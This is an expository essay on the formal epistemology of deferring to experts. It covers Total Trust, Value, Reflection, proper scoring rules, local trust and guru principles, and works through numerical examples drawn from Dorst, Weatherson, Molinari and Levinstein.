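The expert is modest, so nobody can reflect it. But if you give each world a probability of 0.5, the expert is more confident than you are of whichever world is actual. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if world a is actual, and treat dollars as utility.

| Price of the ticket | What the expert does at a | What the expert does at b | Your expected gain if you delegate | Your expected gain if you decide |
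|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | Buys, gains $85 | Buys, loses $15 | $35 | $35 |
| $60 | Buys, gains $40 | Declines | $20 | $0 |
| $95 | Declines | Declines | $0 | $0 |

At any price between $20 and $90, the expert buys exactly when the ticket will pay. At lower prices it buys in both worlds, and at higher prices it buys in neither, as you would. So you never expect to lose by letting the expert decide about the ticket.

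Other principals totally trust this expert too if and only if their credence p in a is between 0.2 and 0.9, inclusive. Let X be worth x at a and y at b. The expert's estimate of X is then 0.9x + 0.1y at a and 0.2x + 0.8y at b. Suppose x is larger than y, so that the estimate is higher at a. If the threshold is between the two estimates, a principal who learns that the expert's estimate is at or above it learns that a is actual. The principal's estimate becomes x, which is higher than either of the expert's. If the threshold is no higher than 0.2x + 0.8y, the principal learns nothing, because the expert's estimate is at or above it at both worlds. The principal's estimate stays at px + (1 − p)y, which is at least 0.2x + 0.8y only if p is at least 0.2. When y is larger than x, the same reasoning shows that p must be at most 0.9.

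A principal with a credence of 0.1 in a is already sure that the expert is more confident of a than they are. The principal values a ticket on a at $10 and knows that the expert would buy it for $15 whichever world is actual.

The anti-expert fails the test, because a principal who is 50-50 on a is certain that a is false on the supposition that the anti-expert's credence in a is at least 0.8. Yet the principal's expectation of the anti-expert's credence in a is 0.5, which matches the principal's own credence. The old requirement that your credence match your expectation of the expert's is therefore not sufficient for Value. It is not necessary either, since the corresponding expectation in the frame above is 0.55.

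### Why trust about claims was too weak

Total Trust repairs an earlier principle called Trust, which applies only to claims. Dorst proposed Trust in *Evidence* (2020), where he argued that evidence must sometimes leave people unsure what it supports, but that they should always be disposed to treat it as a guide. Under Trust, for any claims A and B, if you suppose that B is true and that the expert's credence in A given B is at least t, your credence in A must be at least t.

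Dorst proved that Value implies Trust. He also proved that Trust implies Value in frames where all the candidate functions come from conditioning a single prior on different evidence, and he conjectured that Trust implies Value in general. Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, who later became his co-authors, used a computer to find a counterexample with three worlds.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected payoff of the gamble |
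|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences if 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert's credences if 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Expert's credences if 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Principal's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Payoff of the gamble | 29 | −3 | −13 | |

The expert would accept the gamble at every world, but the principal expects to lose from it. The principal therefore doesn't value the expert, even though Trust holds for every pair of claims. The disagreement appears only when a gamble combines all three worlds with different payoffs. Nothing seems wrong when the worlds are considered one at a time. For example, the principal's credence in world 1 is 0.17, and the expert's lies somewhere from 0.15 to 0.45.

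Dorst and colleagues illustrate the gap between Trust and Total Trust with a triangle. Each point in it represents a probability function over three worlds, and each corner represents certainty in one of them. A gamble and a threshold divide the triangle along a straight line, with the functions that put the gamble's expected payoff above the threshold on one side and the rest on the other. The line is parallel to a side of the triangle if the gamble is a simple bet on one claim, and passes through a corner if it is a conditional bet. Trust covers only these two kinds of line, while Total Trust covers every straight line, including the one that separates the principal in the table from all three of the expert's possible functions. Many ordinary decisions have more than two possible payoffs, so an expert who satisfied only Trust could be a bad choice to manage your investments.

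### Which experts anyone can trust

An expert may give the actual world a higher probability than any other world, whichever world is actual, and still not be worth trusting. The last column of this frame from Dorst and colleagues gives the expected payoff of a gamble that pays 5 at world 1, −1 at world 2 and −10 at world 3.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
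| If 1 is actual | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 | −0.25 |
| If 2 is actual | 6/16 | 8/16 | 2/16 | 0.125 |
| If 3 is actual | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 | −4 |

The expert takes the gamble only at world 2, where it loses. If the expert at world 2 learned that its estimate was positive, it could infer that world 2 was actual, and its estimate would fall to −1. No principal totally trusts this expert. But if the middle row were 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16, a principal with credence 1/3 in each world would totally trust it.

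Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the general condition for total trust. A candidate's informed self is the probability function it would have on learning that it was the expert. You totally trust an expert if and only if your probability function is a weighted average of the candidates you think possible, and each of those candidates is a weighted average of its informed self and the other candidates it thinks possible.

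In the frame with 0.9 and 0.2, the informed self at a assigns probability 1 to a, and the other candidate assigns it 0.2. The expert's 0.9 is an average of these, with a weight of 7/8 on the informed self. At b, the informed self assigns probability 0 to a and the other candidate assigns it 0.9, so the expert's 0.2 is an average with a weight of 7/9 on the informed self. With the anti-expert, the informed self at a assigns 1 to a and the other candidate assigns it 0.8, and no average of those is as low as the anti-expert's 0.2. In the three-world frame, the altered middle row is an average with weights of 1/3 on its informed self, 7/12 on the top row and 1/12 on the bottom row. The original middle row is not such an average, because it would need a negative weight on the bottom row.

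Dorst and colleagues interpret the theorem in terms of disagreement. Suppose several people think through a problem, find that their hunches differ, and each adjust for the possibility of having reasoned badly. The informed self of the person who in fact reasoned well is that person's original hunch, with no allowance for self-doubt. The theorem requires this person's adjusted opinion to be a mixture of that hunch and the others' adjusted opinions. It doesn't specify the proportions, so it doesn't settle how far people should give way when they disagree.

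The theorem also helps complete the proof that Total Trust implies Value when there are more than two options. Suppose you totally trust the expert but expect to do better with some option than by delegating. Since your function is an average of the candidates, that option must also have a higher expected value than delegating under at least one candidate. Among all pairs of a candidate and an option, choose the pair where the option's expected value under the candidate exceeds that of delegating by the most, say by 10 units. Assume for simplicity that no two options have the same expected value under any candidate.

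The option in this pair must be the candidate's favourite, because a better option would have made the shortfall larger. The candidate would also choose this option if it were the expert, so the expected shortfall is zero under its informed self. It is at most 10 under each of the other candidates. The candidate is an average of all these functions, and Dorst and colleagues prove that the weight on its informed self is always above zero. Its own expected shortfall must therefore be less than 10, which contradicts the assumption. To deal with ties, they add a bonus to each option the expert picks, making it the unique favourite, and show that delegation still falls short if the bonuses are small enough.

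### Free evidence and later selves

Value is related to a much older result. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Suppose exactly one item on a list is true, you will learn which one, and you can choose an option before or after learning it. If you wait, you can still choose the option you would have chosen at the start, and you will switch only if another looks at least as good given what you have learned. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, concludes that a rational agent with precise credences would never pay to turn the evidence down. The result also requires that learning the evidence not change your utilities, as reading the last page of a detective novel might if you were about to read the book.

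Suppose a forecaster will announce either an 80% or a 20% chance of rain, each equally likely, and you will adopt her figure. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains costs $60. Without the forecast, you think rain is 50% likely, so you decline the ticket. If you wait for the forecast, you will buy the ticket if she announces 80%, for an expected gain of $20, and decline it if she announces 20%. Since each announcement is equally likely, waiting is worth $10. If the ticket cost $90, you would decline it whatever she announced, so the forecast would be worth nothing to you but would do no harm.

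Good's theorem is a case of Value in which the expert is your later self. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, points out that David Blackwell proved a more general result in 1953, and that Peirce and Ramsey had even earlier versions. Blackwell showed that if each of two experiments reveals which item on its own list is true, and the first always reveals at least as much as the second, then the first is at least as valuable, whatever your prior and whatever decision you face.

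Brian Skyrms (1990) and Simon Huttegger (2014) connected these results to Reflection. For an expert who is certain of being the expert, Value and Reflection are equivalent. If you reflect the expert, then supposing its function is ρ, you assign every option the same expected utility as ρ does, so the option the expert would pick is also the best in your view. This holds for each function the expert might have, so you are happy to delegate.

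The reverse holds because Value implies New Reflection, which is the same as Reflection for experts of this kind. Suppose again that Alice, on learning that Bob is the better forecaster, settles on 40% for rain instead of his informed 75%. A $60 ticket pays $100 if it rains, but the sale is cancelled unless Bob is the better forecaster. Bob would buy the ticket. Alice expects to lose $20 on it if he is the better forecaster and nothing otherwise, so she would rather not let him decide.

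Value also bears on the Dutch book arguments for Reflection. Suppose you face one decision before your credences change and another afterwards, and can decline to bet each time. Dorst and colleagues show that a bookie can use such a pair to guarantee you a loss, even though you choose rationally each time, if and only if you do not value your later credences. This result requires the options in each decision to be the same at every world. Williamson, and later Das, showed that a bookie who can vary the price between worlds has more power. In the frame with 0.9 and 0.2, he could sell your later self a ticket that pays $100 at a, at the price that self considers fair. You would pay $90 at a, for a gain of $10, and $20 at b, for a loss of $20. If you give each world 0.5, you expect to lose $5, even though you value these later credences. Dorst and colleagues reply that a ticket sold at two prices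 is really two options. They doubt that such losses reveal irrationality but say the matter needs more discussion.

Good's argument assumes that exactly one of the things you might learn is true, so it doesn't cover a glimpse of the unmarked clock. In 1989 John Geanakoplos proved that evidence can violate this assumption and still be worth having if it meets three conditions. First, it never rules out the truth. Second, at any world your evidence leaves open, you would have evidence at least as strong as you have now. Third, any two bodies of evidence you might have are either incompatible or one includes the other. The clock fails the third condition, because "19, 20 or 21" and "20, 21 or 22" overlap without either including the other. The rational credence after a glimpse also fails Total Trust, since it favours an even-numbered position exactly when the position is odd.

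Dorst and colleagues hold that the rational response to your evidence always deserves deference. If so, Value restricts what evidence can be like, and the simplified clock model must be wrong. They note that they still need to explain why evidence has the required structure. Someone who finds the clock model convincing can conclude instead that a rational opinion is sometimes a bad guide. Weatherson reports that Williamson and Das have criticised arguments that draw conclusions about the structure of evidence from its value.

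Weatherson also shows that, among experts who are all worth trusting, the better-informed one may be the worse one to delegate a decision to. Suppose three worlds are equally likely and a gamble pays 3, 9 and −6 at worlds 1, 2 and 3. The table shows which worlds each of two experts has not ruled out.

| Actual world | Open to the better-informed expert | Choice and payoff | Open to the less-informed expert | Choice and payoff |
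|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | Declines, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | Accepts, 3 |
| 2 | 2 | Accepts, 9 | 2, 3 | Accepts, 9 |
| 3 | 3 | Declines, 0 | 3 | Declines, 0 |
| Average | | 3 | | 4 |

Taking the gamble yourself is worth 2, and letting either expert decide is worth more. But at world 1, the better-informed expert has ruled out the most profitable world and turns down a gamble that would have won. Blackwell's result that more information is better doesn't cover experts who may be unsure what their own evidence is.

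### Choosing before the report

Value compares delegating with deciding on your present probabilities, before you hear the expert's credences. Once you hear them, you may no longer want to delegate. Suppose again that the expert's credence in a is 0.9 if a is actual and 0.2 if b is, and that you give each world 0.5. A ticket that pays $100 if a is actual costs $15. You are content to let the expert decide. Then you hear that its credence in a is 0.2. The expert still recommends buying, since it values the ticket at $20, but you can infer that b is actual and the ticket is worthless.

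If you can hear the expert's report and then decide yourself, you should. At a price of $95, the expert declines at both worlds, but if you hear "0.9", you know that a is actual, so you accept and make $5. *Local Trust*, a LessWrong post about the theory, ranks your own credence after hearing the expert's first, the expert's credence second, and the credence you started with third. Under Reflection, your updated credence equals the expert's, so the first two tie.

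Delegation is therefore second-best, though common. People delegate because they have too many decisions to review, will be absent, or couldn't work out what the report implied. The theory gives the conditions under which delegating is at least as good, in expectation, as acting on their current opinions.

Value is a high standard because it covers every decision, including bets about who the expert is. Dorst and colleagues also define versions limited to one question, such as tomorrow's weather. They prove that, for a single quantity, you totally trust the expert's estimate if and only if you expect it to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure.

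### Infinitely many worlds and imprecise credences

The equivalence theorem is a result about finite frames. Weatherson reports that three recent theorems about deference, including one from Dorst and colleagues, hold in all finite frames but fail in some infinite ones. One of his examples concerns Geanakoplos's conditions. Someone draws a number at random between 0 and 1. If the number is x, the expert learns only that it is at least x. For every x there is a bet that pays x if the number is greater than x and loses 1 otherwise. On learning that the number is at least x, the expert is certain that it is greater than x, because the probability that it equals x is zero. The expert therefore chooses the bet for x and loses 1, whatever the number is. A person who learned nothing could take the bet for 0 and be certain not to lose.

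The expert meets all of Geanakoplos's conditions and still loses every time. A proof like the one for finite frames would fail here because it needs a candidate with the largest expected shortfall. The expected shortfall for the expert who has learned that the number is at least x is 1 + x, which approaches 2 but never reaches it, so no candidate has the largest. The payoff of each bet jumps at a single point, and Weatherson leaves open whether the problem would remain if payoffs had to vary smoothly. A principal who distinguishes only finitely many outcomes can ignore the example, but a model in which a forecaster may announce any number between 0 and 1 already has infinitely many worlds.

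The theory also assumes that the principal and the expert both have precise probabilities. Molinari drops this assumption and represents a person's opinions with a set of probability functions. The person finds a gamble desirable if every function in the set gives it a positive expected payoff.

Molinari uses a puzzle from Roger White to show that Good's theorem fails for people like this. Jack knows whether some claim A is true, and you have no idea, so the functions in your set give A every probability between 0 and 1. Jack paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you can't tell which is heads. He then writes "A" on one side and "not A" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. Suppose the coin lands with "A" facing up. It has landed heads if and only if A is true, so the functions in your set now give heads every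 probability between 0 and 1. The same happens if "not A" faces up.

Before the toss, a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails has an expected payoff of $5, so you would accept it. Once you have seen the toss, the bet has a positive expected payoff on some functions in your set but not on others, so you may also decline it. The standard extensions of decision theory to imprecise credences then at least permit you to pay a small sum to avoid seeing the toss.

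Molinari argues that people with imprecise credences can still value evidence in the sense of deferring to the self who has it. He defines two principles. Under Strong Total Trust, you find a gamble desirable on the supposition that the expert does. Under Weak Total Trust, you do not find the opposite side of the gamble desirable on that supposition. If every credence is precise and no world has probability zero, both are equivalent to Total Trust. He proves that you always strongly trust the self who will learn which item on a list is true. This holds because a sum of desirable gambles is itself desirable, so a gamble that is desirable given each of several items is also desirable given that one of them is true.

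This vindicates evidence less fully than Good's theorem does. In the painted-coin case, your later self finds neither the bet on heads nor the opposite bet desirable, whichever side comes up. Strong Total Trust therefore requires nothing of you about that bet, and you can satisfy the principle while paying to avoid the toss. Molinari accepts that valuing evidence in his sense is easier than never paying to avoid it. He sees it as an advantage that his principles don't depend on any theory of how people with imprecise credences should make a series of choices.

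His principles also permit deference to modest experts. The imprecise version of Reflection, which tells you to adopt the expert's whole set of functions, rules that out for the same reason the precise version does.

Strong Total Trust can be restated in terms of delegation. Suppose a sealed box contains option B if the expert strictly prefers B to option A, and contains A otherwise. You strongly trust the expert if and only if, for every pair of options, you strictly prefer the box to A whenever the box might contain B. Weak Total Trust requires only that you never strictly prefer A to the box. Molinari's results cover only choices between two options, and he leaves open whether similar principles could apply to choices among more. Two people can have the same preferences between every pair of options but different sets of probability functions, and on some decision rules they may then choose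 differently among three options.

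## Expecting the other function to be more accurate

Someone who lets a forecaster place their bets on the weather would probably explain that her probabilities are closer to the truth than their own. Dorst and colleagues find this explanation natural, and they prove that expecting her to be more accurate does justify letting her bet for you, if you expect it on enough different measures of accuracy. With only one measure, you can expect an expert to be more accurate than you and still be right not to let her bet for you.

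### Scoring a probability

Let v be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. A score measures how far a credence x is from v. The best known is the Brier score, the squared distance (v − x)². A forecaster who says 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so we can call scores losses.

The plain distance between x and v has a serious defect as a measure, though it may look more natural. Suppose you are 70% confident of rain. If you keep that credence, you expect its distance from the truth to be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If you switched to 100%, you would expect a distance of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.30. You would therefore expect to become more accurate by becoming certain of rain, even though you have learned nothing about the weather. Under the Brier score, you expect to do better by keeping your 70%, with a loss of 0.21 rather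 than the 0.30 you would expect from switching to 100%.

A score is strictly proper if every reasoner expects their own credence to have a lower loss than any other particular number. The Brier score is strictly proper, but plain distance is not.

### A rival whose figure you know

To see why the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose that your credence in rain is π and a colleague's is p, and that you know both numbers. Your expectation of her loss is

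π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = π(1 − π) + (p − π)²

Both sides multiply out to π − 2πp + p². The term π(1 − π) is the loss you expect from your own credence, so you expect your colleague's loss to exceed yours by (p − π)². If your credence is 70% and hers is 90%, you expect a loss of 0.21 for yourself and 0.25 for her.

This can be surprising, because you also think her figure will probably be closer to the truth than yours. If it rains, 90% is closer than 70%, and you think rain is 70% likely. But if it stays dry, her loss will be 0.81 and yours will be 0.49, a difference large enough to outweigh her more likely advantage if it rains. So you can't know a colleague's credence, keep a different one, and also expect hers to have the lower Brier score.

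The argument depends on p being a known number. Before you hear a forecaster's probability, you can expect it to be high on wet days and low on dry ones, but a fixed number can't vary with the weather. So you can expect another function to be more accurate than your own only if you don't yet know its values.

### A rival whose figure you have not heard

Suppose a forecaster is about to announce her probability of rain. Let q be the credence in rain you would have after hearing her announce p. You would then expect her loss to be q(1 − q) + (p − q)², by the formula above with q in place of π. Your present expectation of her loss is the average of this quantity over everything she might announce, weighted by your probability for each announcement.

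The average of q is your present credence π, because you can't expect her announcement to make you more confident overall. The average of q² is therefore π² plus the variance of q, which measures how widely your possible later credences are spread around π. Substituting these gives

expected loss of the expert = π(1 − π) − Var(q) + E[(p − q)²]

where E is your expectation. The first term is what you expect to lose by keeping your own credence. The second is the expert's resolution, or how far her different reports separate wet days from dry ones. The third is the loss from poor calibration, which arises when her figure differs from the one you think her report supports. You expect her to beat you exactly when she gains more from resolution than she loses from poor calibration.

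In the table, you are 50% confident of rain and think each forecaster is equally likely to give her high or low figure. The first forecaster always says 50%.

| Forecaster | Your credence after each report | Resolution | Calibration loss | Her expected loss | Your expected loss after hearing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 80% or 20%, and you adopt it | 80% or 20% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
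| Says 80% or 20%, and you move part of the way | 65% or 35% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.25 | 0.2275 |
| Says 60% or 40%, always on the right side | 100% or 0% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Says 80% or 20%, always on the wrong side | 0% or 100% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

Suppose you are 50% confident that it will rain. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated in your view, but her forecasts are of no use to you. Another forecaster says either 60% or 40%, and it always rains when she says 60% and never when she says 40%. She is badly underconfident, but her squared error is always 0.4², or 0.16, while you expect yours to be 0.25.

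That underconfident forecaster comes from *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a paper about when people should delegate decisions to AI systems. They point out that you should let her decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, whatever the ticket's price. If it costs $50, she buys it only on wet days, so you expect to gain $25, compared with nothing if you decide for yourself. If it costs $90, she never buys it, and neither would you without a forecast. But if you heard her say 60%, you would want to buy the $90 ticket, and she would still decline it.

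A listener can correct poor calibration but not poor resolution. Once you know how the anti-expert in the bottom row is miscalibrated, her report is as informative as the underconfident forecaster's, and hearing either reduces your loss to zero. You would delegate only to the underconfident forecaster, because a delegate acts on her own probability without your correction.

Calibration here means calibration in your opinion. The calculation doesn't refer to the forecaster's record, although you would normally base q on her record if she had one. For forecasters with long records, human or AI, you can make the same calculation with observed frequencies in place of q.

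If you would adopt whatever the expert announces, the calibration loss is zero, and her expected score can't be worse than yours. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives the general result that when people begin with the same prior, the one with more information has the better expected score on any proper scoring rule. Resolution measures how much that information improves the expected Brier score.

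### Scores as collections of bets

The Brier score is one of infinitely many strictly proper scores, and the statistician M. J. Schervish described all of them in 1989. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) presents his result, which has a simple interpretation in terms of bets.

Imagine tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, with one ticket at every price t between 0 and 1. Someone with credence x in rain buys every ticket that costs less than x. If it stays dry, they lose t on each ticket they bought. If it rains, they miss out on 1 − t for each ticket that they thought too expensive. Now add up these amounts, giving some prices more weight than others:

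loss if dry = ∫₀ˣ t λ(dt)

loss if rain = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) λ(dt)

The weights λ can be anything, provided that every interval of prices gets some weight. Schervish proved that every such choice of weights gives a strictly proper score, and that every strictly proper score has this form, apart from constants that don't depend on one's credence. If every price has a weight of 2, the integrals are x² and (1 − x)², which is the Brier score. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability one gave to what happened, puts much more weight on prices close to 0 and 1. It penalizes a forecaster who was 99% sure and wrong far more than one who was 90% sure and wrong.

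The difference between your expected loss and the expert's is therefore a weighted sum over prices, in which each term compares letting her decide whether to buy the ticket at that price with deciding yourself. Buying or declining a ticket is a choice between two options, and the proof that Total Trust implies Value showed that you don't expect to do worse by leaving such a choice to an expert you trust. This holds at every price, so you don't expect a greater loss from her credence than from yours, however the prices are weighted.

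Conversely, suppose trust fails at some price. If there are only finitely many figures she might announce, trust also fails across a range of nearby prices. You will then expect to do better than she does on a score that puts enough weight on this range. So you trust an expert about whether it will rain if and only if you expect her to be at least as accurate as you on every strictly proper score. Benjamin Levinstein, one of Dorst's co-authors, proved this equivalence in 2019 for continuous scores.

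### Why one score is not enough

Both halves of the equivalence matter, because an expert can do better than you on the Brier score without deserving your trust. Here is a two-possibility version of an example that Dorst and colleagues credit to Richard Pettigrew. Suppose you are 20% confident of rain. The forecaster will be certain of rain if it is going to rain, and 40% confident of rain if it is going to stay dry.

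You expect a Brier loss of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, from your own credence. Her loss is 0 if it rains and 0.16 if it stays dry, so you expect a loss of 0.8 × 0.16, or 0.128, from hers. But you know that her probability of rain is at least 40% whatever the weather, and yours is 20%. So she will always buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains when it is offered at 30 cents, and you expect to lose 10 cents on each one.

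She costs you money on tickets priced between 20 and 40 cents, but makes you money on tickets priced above 40 cents, because she buys those only when it is going to rain. The Brier score weights all prices equally, and with equal weights her gains exceed her losses. If you double the weight on prices between 20 and 40 cents, the resulting score is still strictly proper, but you expect her to do slightly worse on it than you.

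Expecting her to have the lower squared error on every quantity that you and she might estimate does not guarantee trust either. Pettigrew's original example, which has three worlds, meets this requirement, but trust still fails. Dorst and colleagues found no case in which the requirement holds and New Reflection fails, but they leave open whether there is one. If the requirement covers only Brier scores on claims, New Reflection can fail too.

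Some philosophers have argued that the Brier score is the only legitimate measure of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions from 2010 that single it out, one from Leitgeb and Pettigrew and one from D'Agostino and Sinigaglia. It also describes weaker conditions, from Williams and Pettigrew, that admit every continuous strictly proper score that adds up the losses on separate claims. If the Brier score were the only legitimate measure, you could expect an expert to be more accurate by that measure and still rightly refuse to let her place your bets.

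Dorst and colleagues take this as a reason to accept many measures of accuracy. They leave open whether people are free to choose how they value accuracy, whether there is one correct measure and reasonable people can be unsure which it is, or whether it is indeterminate which measure is correct. Their argument will persuade someone who already thinks that an expert is worth delegating to because they are more accurate. A defender of the Brier score could reply that accuracy and usefulness in decisions are different things.

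If you know what kinds of decisions you will face, one score may be enough. Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right strictly proper score for a practical reasoner depends on the decisions she expects to face. If you will be offered one ticket at a price equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, the Brier score has the right weights. You should then let Pettigrew's forecaster decide, because you expect to gain 1.6 cents by doing so. If you know that the ticket will cost about 30 cents, you should decide for yourself. You need to expect an expert to be more accurate on every score only if you want to be able to trust it at any price.

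### From claims to quantities

Expecting another function to be more accurate about every claim, on every strictly proper score, does not guarantee Total Trust. It guarantees only the part of Total Trust that concerns the probabilities of single claims. That part is weaker than the principle called Trust, which is itself too weak to guarantee Value. In Husic and Fitelson's three-world counterexample to Trust, the principal expects the expert to be at least as accurate about every claim, but expects to lose money on a gamble that the expert would always accept.

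To close this gap, Dorst and colleagues score estimates of quantities as well as credences in claims. They use Campbell-Moore's extension of Schervish's result, in which the quantity's actual value, v, can be any number. If someone estimated x, the loss is the weighted sum of |t − v| over all thresholds t between v and x. Equal weights give squared error again.

The gamble in the counterexample shows why the weights matter here too. The principal estimates that it will pay −0.26, and the expert's estimate is 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the world. Measured by squared error, the principal expects a loss of about 194 from their own estimate and 139 from the expert's, mainly because the expert's estimate is highest at the world where the gamble pays 29. But the decision to accept a gamble depends on whether the estimate is above or below zero. Dorst and colleagues construct a score that gives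 thresholds between −0.1 and 0.1 a thousand times the weight of all others. On this score, the principal expects a loss of 1.082 from their own estimate and 1.107 from the expert's.

For any quantity, you totally trust an expert's estimate if and only if you expect it to be at least as accurate as yours on every strictly proper score for estimates. You expect equal accuracy only if you are certain that her estimate equals yours. Total Trust for all quantities is equivalent to Value, so if you expect an expert to be at least as accurate as you in this way about every quantity, you would also let her make any decision for you. In *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, Levinstein (2023) also argues from accuracy for a principle of deference to objective chance, the Trust Principle. It permits modest chances and is strictly stronger than New Reflection for chance.

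The theorem for estimates covers one quantity at a time. In *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, Molinari (2023) proves a version that scores a whole probability function at once, using measures from Jason Konek. Suppose someone with a given function accepts every gamble whose expected payoff is at least zero and declines the rest. At each world, some of the gambles they accept lose money, and some they decline would have made money. The function's inaccuracy at that world is the total of what they lose and what they miss, over all possible gambles, with some gambles weighted more than others.

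Konek showed that a score of this kind is strictly proper if its weights satisfy three conditions. Every region of gambles, however small, must get some weight. A set of gambles with no volume, such as a single gamble, must get none. Any set of gambles must get the same weight as the set of opposite gambles. Molinari proves that you totally trust an expert if and only if you expect her to be at least as accurate as you on every score in this class.

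His proof compares decisions gamble by gamble. If you and the expert would both accept a gamble or both decline it, the gamble adds the same amount to both your losses and cancels out. If you might decide differently, Total Trust again implies that you don't expect to lose by letting her decide. Conversely, if trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for a region of similar gambles, because with finitely many worlds a small enough change in the payoffs doesn't change her decisions. Under a score that puts enough weight on that region and on the opposite bets, you expect to do better than she does. The proof depends on being free to choose the weights, as with the price of a ticket.

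### Trust limited to one question

Few experts deserve trust on every quantity. A weather forecaster, for instance, deserves trust about rain but not about bananas. Dorst and colleagues give two more examples. People defer to political opponents about what their favourite news network says, but not about whether it is correct. People also defer to their future selves about how busy they will be next month, but not about how much to work today.

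Local trust is trust in an expert on a particular question, where a question is a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. You trust an expert on a question if Total Trust holds for every quantity whose value depends only on the answer. If the question is what tomorrow's weather will be, these quantities include the amount of rain and the highest temperature, but not the number of edible bananas in your kitchen. The accuracy theorem works for each quantity separately, so it applies unchanged to local trust. You can therefore expect the forecaster to be more accurate than you about rain on every suitable score, even if you expect to be more accurate about the bananas.

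Value also has a local version, which covers every decision whose payoffs depend only on the answer to the question. For a yes-or-no question, local value follows from local trust, because any choice among finitely many options can be broken down into tickets like the ones above. Switching to an option that pays more if it rains and less if it doesn't is like buying tickets at a certain price. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that local value and local trust also coincide for questions with more answers. Local trust about the weather doesn't cover decisions that also depend on another subject, such as whether to take the bananas on a picnic.

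### Trusting Alice without copying her

For an expert who is certain of being the expert, global trust is equivalent to Reflection. Local trust is not. Suppose a forecaster called Alice (not the Alice who was comparing Bob and Carol) gives one of four probabilities of rain. She knows exactly what her own probabilities are, so she is not modest. You have these credences about her reports and the weather:

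| Alice's probability of rain | Rain | Dry | Your credence in rain on hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08 | 0 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.12 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 25% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.36 | 0% |

Your overall credence in rain is 40%. If you learned only that Alice was at least 75% confident, you would be left with the top two rows, where rain has probability 0.36 out of a total of 0.48, or exactly 75%. The other thresholds also meet the condition, so you totally trust her about rain. But if you learned that she was exactly 75% confident, you would move only to 70%. You think she is slightly overconfident when she says 75%, so you don't reflect her even though you trust her.

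She passes the test at 75% because "at least 75%" includes the days when she is certain and right, which make up for her overconfidence on the others. Dorst and colleagues give an example with a bigger gap. An expert's probability is 100%, 60% or 0%, and the principal moves to only 50% on learning that it is exactly 60%. But the principal moves to two-thirds on learning only that it is at least 60%, so local trust holds.

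This can happen even though Alice doesn't doubt herself, because the gap comes from something you know and she doesn't. She is an expert on rain, but you have a better idea than she does of what it means when she says 75%. The same is true of the forecaster who says 60% when it always rains.

Global trust would not allow the gap. Suppose a ticket costs $72 and pays $100 if it rains, and the sale is cancelled unless Alice says the probability of rain is 75%. Alice would buy the ticket when she is 75% confident, but you expect to lose $2 if the sale goes through, so you would rather she didn't make this decision. This means you don't trust her globally. You can still trust her on the question of whether it will rain, because the ticket's payoff depends on her report as well as on the weather.

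### After Alice has reported

Now suppose the $72 ticket is an ordinary one, which you can buy whatever Alice says. With your present credence of 40%, you would decline it and gain nothing. If you let Alice decide, she will buy it when she is at least 75% confident of rain. The probability of this is 0.48, and you would then consider rain 75% likely, so you expect to gain 0.48 × $3, or $1.44. Delegating is therefore better if you have to choose before she reports.

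If you can hear Alice's report first, you should buy the ticket only when she says 100%. That policy has an expected value of 0.08 × $28, or $2.24. If she says 75%, you would decline, while she would still buy. The accuracy figures follow the same order. You expect a Brier loss of 0.24 from your present credence, 0.115 from Alice's, and only slightly less, 0.114, from the credence you will have after hearing her report.

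Local trust doesn't determine what that later credence should be. If the probabilities of her four reports and your responses to 100%, 25% and 0% stay the same, you could respond to "75%" with any credence from 70% to 100% and still trust her about rain. Below 70%, your credence in rain given that she was at least 75% confident would drop below 75%, and trust would fail. With any credence from 70% to 100%, you would let her decide about any ticket on rain before you heard her report, but after hearing "75%" you would disagree with her about some tickets unless your credence was exactly 75%.

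## Weighing a reported probability against your own evidence

Suppose your own evidence makes you 20% confident of rain, and a forecaster you trust announces 90%. Trusting her isn't enough to determine how confident you should now be, because you also have to consider what each of you knows that the other doesn't.

### Treating an adviser as a guru

If an adviser lacks some of your information, Elga thinks you should treat her as what he calls a guru, adopting the probability she would have if she had that information too. If X is your extra information, the rule is

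π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | X)

Suppose a forecaster is 5% confident of rain because she doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. Her odds of rain, meaning the probability of rain divided by the probability of no rain, are 1 to 19. If she thinks that seeding multiplies the odds by 4, then learning about it would change her odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. Treating her as a guru means following her judgement even about evidence that only you have. You should then adopt her 17%, even if you would have guessed that seeding multiplies the odds by 20, which gives 51%.

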